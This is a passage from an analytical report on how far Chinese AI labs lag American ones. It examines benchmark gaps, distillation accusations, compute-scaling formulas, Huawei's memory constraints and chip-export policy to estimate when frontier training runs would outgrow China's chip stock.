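- scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI when Moonshot announced it in July 2026. On the hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.
- In tests of cyberattack ability, K3 scored 32.2 per cent against an average of 76.2 for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.
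- Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The best of them in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.
- CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across five fields, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

The newest result is for Kimi K3.1 Pro. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days on one index, but trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. K3 had ranked third on the latter index in July.

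China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A percentage doesn't show how long the gap will take to close, and on a nearly solved benchmark even a weaker model will score within a few per cent of the best one.

### Why Liang's estimate is longer

Liang Wenfeng told investors that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies but had achieved comparable results with about one-twentieth of their computing power. According to Zhang's report of the unconfirmed minutes, DeepSeek hopes to cut the lag to three to six months.

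Liang was describing his own company, while Epoch AI's average is based on whichever Chinese model was best at the time. That explains only part of the difference, since CAISI put DeepSeek's own V4 Pro eight months behind.

He may also have been looking forwards. Epoch AI's lag measures how long ago American models had the score that Chinese models have now, but someone running a lab might care more about how long it will take to reach today's frontier. The two can differ a lot. scaling01 projected that Moonshot, if it kept improving at its past rate, would need about 8.6 months from the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to match it, while the backward-looking lag for K3 was about five months.

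Liang may also have had unreleased American models in mind, or abilities that benchmarks don't measure. The minutes don't define the lag, so 12 to 18 months is probably his overall impression.

It is also unclear what the one-twentieth refers to. It fits single training runs, since the run for the 800-billion-parameter model that Liang described would take about 25 times as much compute as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It doesn't fit the companies' total chips, since OpenAI had about 85 times as many H100e as DeepSeek. If it refers to training runs, "comparable results" presumably means results comparable to what American labs had a year or more earlier.

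### Epoch AI's analysis of labs with little compute

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI considers whether a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute can make up the difference through efficiency. A tenfold gap is realistic, and some labs face a larger one. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

The article uses case studies and a simple test instead of a mathematical model. By that test, a method narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than the larger one. If both labs become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

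By this test, inventing better methods probably doesn't help Chinese labs catch up. A shortage of chips pushes them to look for savings, and risky ideas take less compute to try in small runs. But larger labs can try more ideas, and several major advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from labs with plenty of compute. Some innovations, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, also save more compute at larger scale. The American labs OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

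Copying other labs' ideas helps followers, but American labs also copy Chinese ones, and copying takes time. Even a lab that understood a new American model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own version, and the American lab would keep improving in the meantime.

Distillation is different because only the lab that is behind has a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but not tenfold. Epoch concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete fully at the frontier, though a big enough breakthrough could change that.

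This conclusion is a judgement, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the evidence on distillation is thin. The table of training compute doesn't contradict the conclusion. Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's estimated compute, but it came out three months later and scored five points lower, so it didn't show that Moonshot could match OpenAI at the same time.

### What distillation can do

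DeepSeek tested distillation by training smaller Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of R1. Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics benchmarks (AIME and MATH) and one of graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
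| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to R1 on MATH but well below it on the harder tests. A lab that wants a model for one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a good general model.

Distillation also needs little data. Epoch AI estimates that a lab can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, less than 0.03 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. But the student model must already be capable, so the lab still needs to pre-train it. The lab usually also has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model reason well across many kinds of task.

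### The evidence of large-scale distillation

American companies and agencies accuse Chinese labs of distilling American models on a huge scale. Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a Washington think tank. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI has made similar accusations.

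In September 2026, three US agencies accused these four companies, as well as Z.ai and StepFun, of industrial-scale distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Osmonbekov reports that the agencies also think distillation let DeepSeek understate the cost of training V3.

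China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That argument doesn't rebut the charge that the companies used fake accounts to get around restrictions.

Chinese labs have probably distilled American models on a large scale, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they gained. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would yield about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what it takes to distil R1. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek's and Moonshot's best models had almost the same ECI score, though Anthropic attributes more than 20 times as many exchanges to Moonshot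 as to DeepSeek.

This comparison isn't conclusive, because Anthropic can count only the exchanges with its own models that it detects. DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models. Just Security reports that in 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

Brookings thinks distillation only partly explains Chinese labs' results, because the labs' technical reports describe real innovations that American AI leaders recognise. According to scaling01, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since autumn 2025. Distillation is one possible reason. Others are that catching up may be easier than leading, and that labs can train specifically for the skills a well-known index tests.

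### Access to rivals' models

Distillation works only while the stronger model's owner lets outsiders use it, or fails to stop them. American labs can block suspicious accounts, or restrict their best models to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A Chinese lab would then have to distill the weaker models still on sale.

Distillation is harder to block when a model is sold to the public. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. In April 2026 the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns and help companies coordinate against them, but Lawfare found the measures underwhelming. One source partly blamed American safeguards for the delay of Z.ai's flagship model, which may be an early sign that the safeguards are having some effect.

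tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other channels. On this view, today's lag is a poor guide to how Chinese labs would do without American models to learn from. Distillation lets a lab benefit from compute that a rival has already spent. Someone still has to spend it, so distillation doesn't show that frontier models have become cheap to create.

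### When compute binds and when it doesn't

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, while the largest American training runs grow fourfold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown at about the assumed fourfold rate and OpenAI's has grown threefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5's ECI score eleven months later with a little over a third of GPT-5's estimated compute, which roughly fits the assumed efficiency gain.

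The largest American run in year 0 takes 100 units of compute, and a smaller lab can afford 10.

| Year | Largest American run | Compute to match the year-0 model | Smaller lab, no growth | Smaller lab, fourfold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 400 | 33 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 11 | 10 | 160 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 3.7 | 10 | 640 |

Even with no growth in compute, the smaller lab can match the year-0 model after about 25 months, so limited compute doesn't prevent it from eventually reaching a fixed level. But it would take 40 months to match the American model of year 1, and longer to match each later one.

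If the lab's compute also grows fourfold a year, it stays about 11 months behind. During each year of delay, the lab's own compute quadruples and the compute it needs falls to a third, so its position improves twelvefold. The lag in years is therefore:

lag = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(3 × 4)

A tenfold compute disadvantage delays the lab by about 11 months. With 10 per cent more compute throughout, it would reach each level about two weeks earlier, and with twice as much, about three months earlier. So if the lab's goal is to keep up with the frontier, compute is a binding constraint, even though it can eventually reach any given level.

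With a twentyfold compute disadvantage, the formula gives a lag of 14 to 15 months, in the middle of Liang's range of 12 to 18. If the assumed rates are about right, ordinary improvements in method are enough to explain how DeepSeek, following the leaders, got its results with a twentieth of the compute, without any special Chinese talent for efficiency.

Epoch AI's average lag of seven months corresponds to a compute disadvantage of only about fourfold, while the best pairs of Chinese and American models in the earlier table suggest a disadvantage of eight- to sixteenfold. Distillation or unusually good engineering could explain the two- to fourfold difference, which is similar to Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold.

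The example assumes that good methods spread immediately and that labs need no experiments. Labs do need experiments, but matching last year's model probably takes fewer than making the next advance. Since most research spending goes to work other than final training runs, needing fewer experiments could save a follower a lot of money.

Last year's capabilities are enough for many users. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Fortune that Chinese models do "reasonably well" on around 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American models. Kanitkar said American models are still better at the most complex tasks.

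## Whether growing training runs will outgrow the national total

A frontier-scale run would have taken about 4.5 per cent of China's chips at the start of 2026, but training runs are growing faster than China's stock of chips. If runs grow fourfold a year and the stock grows by 50 per cent a year, one run will need half of the chips by about mid-2028. The national total would then limit even a lab with the whole country's support. Slower growth in American runs could postpone that date by years, but pooling more chips would do so only by months.

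### The crossing time

Let s be the share of China's stock that a frontier run needs today. Each year the compute a run needs grows by a factor g and the stock grows by a factor n, so the share grows by a factor of g/n. The time until a run needs some larger share S is:

years = ln(S/s) ÷ ln(g/n)

To get from 4.5 to 50 per cent, the share has to grow about elevenfold. The table shows how many years that takes, counting from the start of 2026:

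| | n = 1.5 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g = 3 | 3.5 | 5.9 | Never |
| g = 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| g = 5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

The time until training runs outgrow the national total depends much more on the growth rates than on the starting point. With g = 4 and n = 2, it varies only from 2.9 to 4.3 years across ChinaTalk's range for the national total. Raising n from 2 to 3 adds almost five years.

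Half of the stock is a generous limit for one run, since everyone else in China would share the other half. If a single run could use at most 20 per cent, the times for g = 4 would fall to 1.5, 2.2 and 5.2 years.

### How fast frontier runs grow

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's summary of its research gives a 90 per cent range of four- to sixfold. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives a similar figure of 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

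The trend is less certain for the past two years because American labs have mostly stopped publishing the size of their runs. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is twice the size of the run Liang described. Starting from Grok 4 instead would make the crossing come about a year earlier if g = 4 and n = 2.

If the largest training runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest in mid-2026 would have taken 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. To finish it in 75 days at 30 per cent MFU, a lab would need 1.3 million H100e, or 46 per cent of China's stock. The largest run would then be close to outgrowing the national total. An American lab could do such a run, since Epoch AI now estimates that Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100e, but nobody has announced one, so either growth has slowed or labs are not disclosing their largest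 runs.

It also isn't obvious that a Chinese lab has to match the largest run, since GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with far less estimated compute.

In the formula, g refers to growth in the chips a run occupies, whereas Epoch AI measures total FLOP, which has also grown because runs last longer. Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, so fivefold annual growth in FLOP needed only about 3.6-fold growth in computing capacity. But Epoch AI also thinks that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. After that, growth in FLOP would slow unless labs increased capacity fivefold a year. Taking g = 4 is a compromise between the 3.6-fold and fivefold rates.

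In data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that training runs for the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold elsewhere. The size of the gap depends partly on the method used to fit the trend. A fit that allowed for a sudden jump in 2021 gave 3.5-fold for China, and another reasonable fit gave 4.3-fold elsewhere.

The rate appears similar for newer models. DeepSeek's runs grew about 2.2-fold a year between V3 and V4-Pro. The rate from V3 to Kimi K3 was about 3.5-fold a year, but this probably overstates the growth of the largest Chinese runs because V3 was small for its time.

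If Chinese labs only need to keep enlarging their own runs, the national total would limit them much later. Starting from K3's 0.4 per cent of the stock, with g = 3 and n = 1.5, a run would need half of the stock after seven years.

### How fast China's stock grows

China probably added about 1.5 million H100e in 2026:

| Source | Added in 2026 (H100e) | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei | 880,000 | Epoch AI's median estimate |
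| Other Chinese makers | 220,000 | Assumes Huawei makes 80% of Chinese AI compute |
| Smuggled chips | 310,000 | Assumes the same number as ChinaTalk estimates for 2025 |
| Licensed Nvidia chips | 80,000 | $2.4 billion of sales at an assumed $30,000 each |
| Total | About 1.5 million | |

Adding that to 2.8 million gives an n of about 1.5. This assumes Chinese companies rent as many chips abroad as before. If they had lost all their rented chips, n would be less than 1.2. If smugglers had brought in a million H100e instead of 310,000, n would be almost 1.8. n would reach 2 only if China had obtained as much compute in one year as it had accumulated in all previous years.

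Nothing suggests that n is near 3. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese companies' share of it has been falling. They owned just over 5 per cent at the end of that year, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's projection for one large site, Huawei's Horinger data centre, implies growth of about 1.45-fold a year until early 2028, which is similar to the growth in the table above.

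### Why memory limits Huawei

Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It forecasts that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so its output would equal 23 million H100 equivalents, compared with 880,000 for Huawei.

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with memory that supplies them with data. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the logic dies. China can make plenty of logic dies. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all those wafers for Ascend dies, it could make tens of millions of dies a year.

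HBM is much scarcer. The United States restricted its export to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had by then stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascends. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its breakdown of Huawei's output that year shows how little of it depends on Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably made in China |
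| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Mostly the remaining foreign stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. The figure for Chinese HBM may also be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming the source. If none of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM were made, Huawei's output would fall by about 120,000 H100e, or 14 per cent.

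Huawei's statements also suggest a shortage. SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said production could hardly meet demand even within China. Huawei also cut the planned size of its largest Ascend 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096.

From 2027 Huawei's output will depend mainly on two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will put 30,000 wafers a month into HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. The model assumes Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM at first and 65 per cent by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more.

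On that basis, Huawei would make around 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. That is down from almost 4 per cent, mainly because Nvidia's output roughly quadruples while Huawei's stays about the same. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but the compute it gets from each gigabyte of memory rises from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia roughly 100 times Huawei's output.

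The 1 per cent forecast leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. Since those make up most of Huawei's output in 2026, the real figure for 2028 will probably be higher.

### Today's runs and those of 2030

CSIS thinks China can match today's largest training runs but warns that combining whatever chips the country can get "will hit a wall in the long run". Training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 25,000 chips, and CSIS cites expert estimates that one frontier model could need millions by 2030. RAND says more cautiously that export controls "may eventually bite harder" if training clusters keep growing.

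Neither compares the growth of training runs with the growth of China's stock of compute year by year. The next table does, for runs that grow threefold or fourfold a year. It assumes China keeps adding 1.5 million H100e a year, which fits Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's output will stay nearly flat until 2028.

| Start of year | China's stock (H100e) | Run, fourfold growth | Share | Run, threefold growth | Share |
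| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 2.8 million | 125,000 | 4.5% | 125,000 | 4.5% |
| 2027 | 4.3 million | 500,000 | 12% | 375,000 | 9% |
| 2028 | 5.8 million | 2 million | 34% | 1.1 million | 19% |
| 2029 | 7.3 million | 8 million | 110% | 3.4 million | 46% |
| 2030 | 8.8 million | 32 million | 364% | 10.1 million | 115% |

With fourfold growth, a single run would need half of the national stock of chips by spring 2028. This is slightly earlier than the formula gives for n = 1.5, because adding a constant number of chips increases the stock by a smaller and smaller percentage. With threefold growth, a run would need half of the stock by early 2029. In both cases, a single run in 2030 would need more chips than the whole country had.

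A run of 32 million H100e is consistent with the estimates CSIS cites. Nvidia's 2027 chips should each equal about 9 H100e in rated performance, so the run would take some 3.7 million of them. The run in the 2028 row also looks feasible for an American company. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China two years earlier.

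The table favors China because it counts all H100e as interchangeable. RAND estimates that replacing a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s would take about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and the ratio is growing. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's best chip is now about 7 times as fast as the Ascend 950 on paper, and the gap will be about 17.5-fold in 2027. At that ratio, replacing 100,000 Nvidia chips would take 1.75 million Ascends, more than Huawei's 2026 production of all models. The gap may be smaller, because Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), and Huawei's roadmap lists it at twice the performance of the 950.

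Chinese labs wouldn't have to stop training once American runs passed half of China's compute stock, but they would fall further behind. Suppose a single Chinese lab then had half of that stock, the stock grew 50% a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year. One year after American runs passed the halfway mark, the lab would need about eight months to match the newest American model. After two years, it would need about sixteen months.

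### What three million H200s would change

In December 2025, the US government announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published that month by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated the effect of large exports. McGuire assumed sales of 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales would be about 9 per cent of Nvidia's computing output for the year, and would give China more compute than it could make for itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029.

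That comparison still looks reasonable, though McGuire supports export controls and wanted to show the downside of loosening them. An H200 counts as one H100e, so 3 million H200s would be more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to make that much in 2028 using only Chinese memory.

Yet the exports would hardly have delayed the point at which one run needs half of China's stock. An extra 3 million H100e in 2026 would have pushed it back only about four months from the date in the table, because of the fourfold growth in runs. Adding the other 4.5 million in 2027 would have brought the delay to about seven months.

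The exports would have had more effect on how many labs could do large runs. McGuire imagined Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance dividing the first 3 million chips equally. Each company would have had 750,000 identical chips well suited to training, enough for six simultaneous runs of the size Liang described.

Actual sales were tiny by comparison. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing also held back imports, approving them case by case. ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received the first deliveries in August (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips but required most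 of them to stay outside the mainland.

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter and is no longer shipping Hopper chips there. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, less than 3 per cent of McGuire's 3 million. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November, days after the resignation of Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the sales arrangement with President Trump. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the arrangement routed the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. Nvidia could resume sales, but for now the H200 adds nothing to n.

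### Faster production, longer runs and more pooling

China's chip production could grow much faster towards 2030. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its total memory capacity by then, and the share it devotes to HBM could rise from 9 per cent to more than 30. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which China as a whole increases its HBM wafers 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. In that case, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030.

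That would more than double China's stock in a single year, but it would come too late if runs keep growing fourfold, because one run would already need 8 million H100e at the start of 2029. If runs grow threefold, a run at the start of 2031 would need about 30 million H100e, and China might have 20 to 27 million. China still couldn't match the run, but it would be much closer than if its production had stayed flat.

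Large-scale smuggling of memory could bring some of that growth forward. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, it would make about 11 million H100e that year. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Huawei could also put slower memory into more of its chips, as it did with the 950PR, though its roadmap to 2029 shows no plans to do so.

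A Chinese lab could also train for longer. Stretching a 75-day run to nine months would cut the number of chips it needs by almost three-quarters. With g = 4 and n = 1.5, this would postpone the crossing by about 16 months, but each model would come out more than six months later.

If the government pooled chips to raise the largest share of national compute that one run could get from 20 to 50 per cent, it would gain only 11 months on the same assumptions. Going from 50 per cent to the two-thirds in the AI Futures Project's scenario would add less than four months. Pooling could greatly improve the position of a lab with less than 1 per cent of the chips today, but a country can only pool its chips once, while American runs may keep growing.

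### American labs may run out of room too

American labs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it, which they can't do forever. Epoch AI illustrates the limit with the two largest independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20 per cent and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. These figures come from the same formula as China's crossing time, with g/n equal to 4/3.

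After that, the labs' computing power could grow only as fast as the world's chip supply. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of world output. To keep computing power growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double that spending every year, even allowing for better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Otherwise the growth in computing power would slow, though the labs could still train better models with the chips they had.

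Recent figures don't show the labs slowing yet. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending is growing three- to fourfold a year, and their compute is growing faster than that because performance per dollar improves by about half each year. Quarterly chip sales are growing about 2.5-fold a year, slower than the threefold in the illustration, so the labs would run out of room to grow sooner.

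A slowdown in the growth of American training runs would help China match them only if it came early enough. If American runs grew fourfold a year until 2031 and China's stock grew threefold, one run would need about 19 per cent of the stock by 2031. If the runs then slowed to threefold growth too, that share would stop rising, and the crossing shown after 8.4 years in the first table would never happen. But if China's stock grew only 1.5-fold or twofold a year, one run would need half of it by 2028 or 2029, before American labs had to slow down. To keep that share below half until 2031, China would have to increase its stock about 2.5-fold every year. In 2026 the stock probably grew about 1.5-fold.
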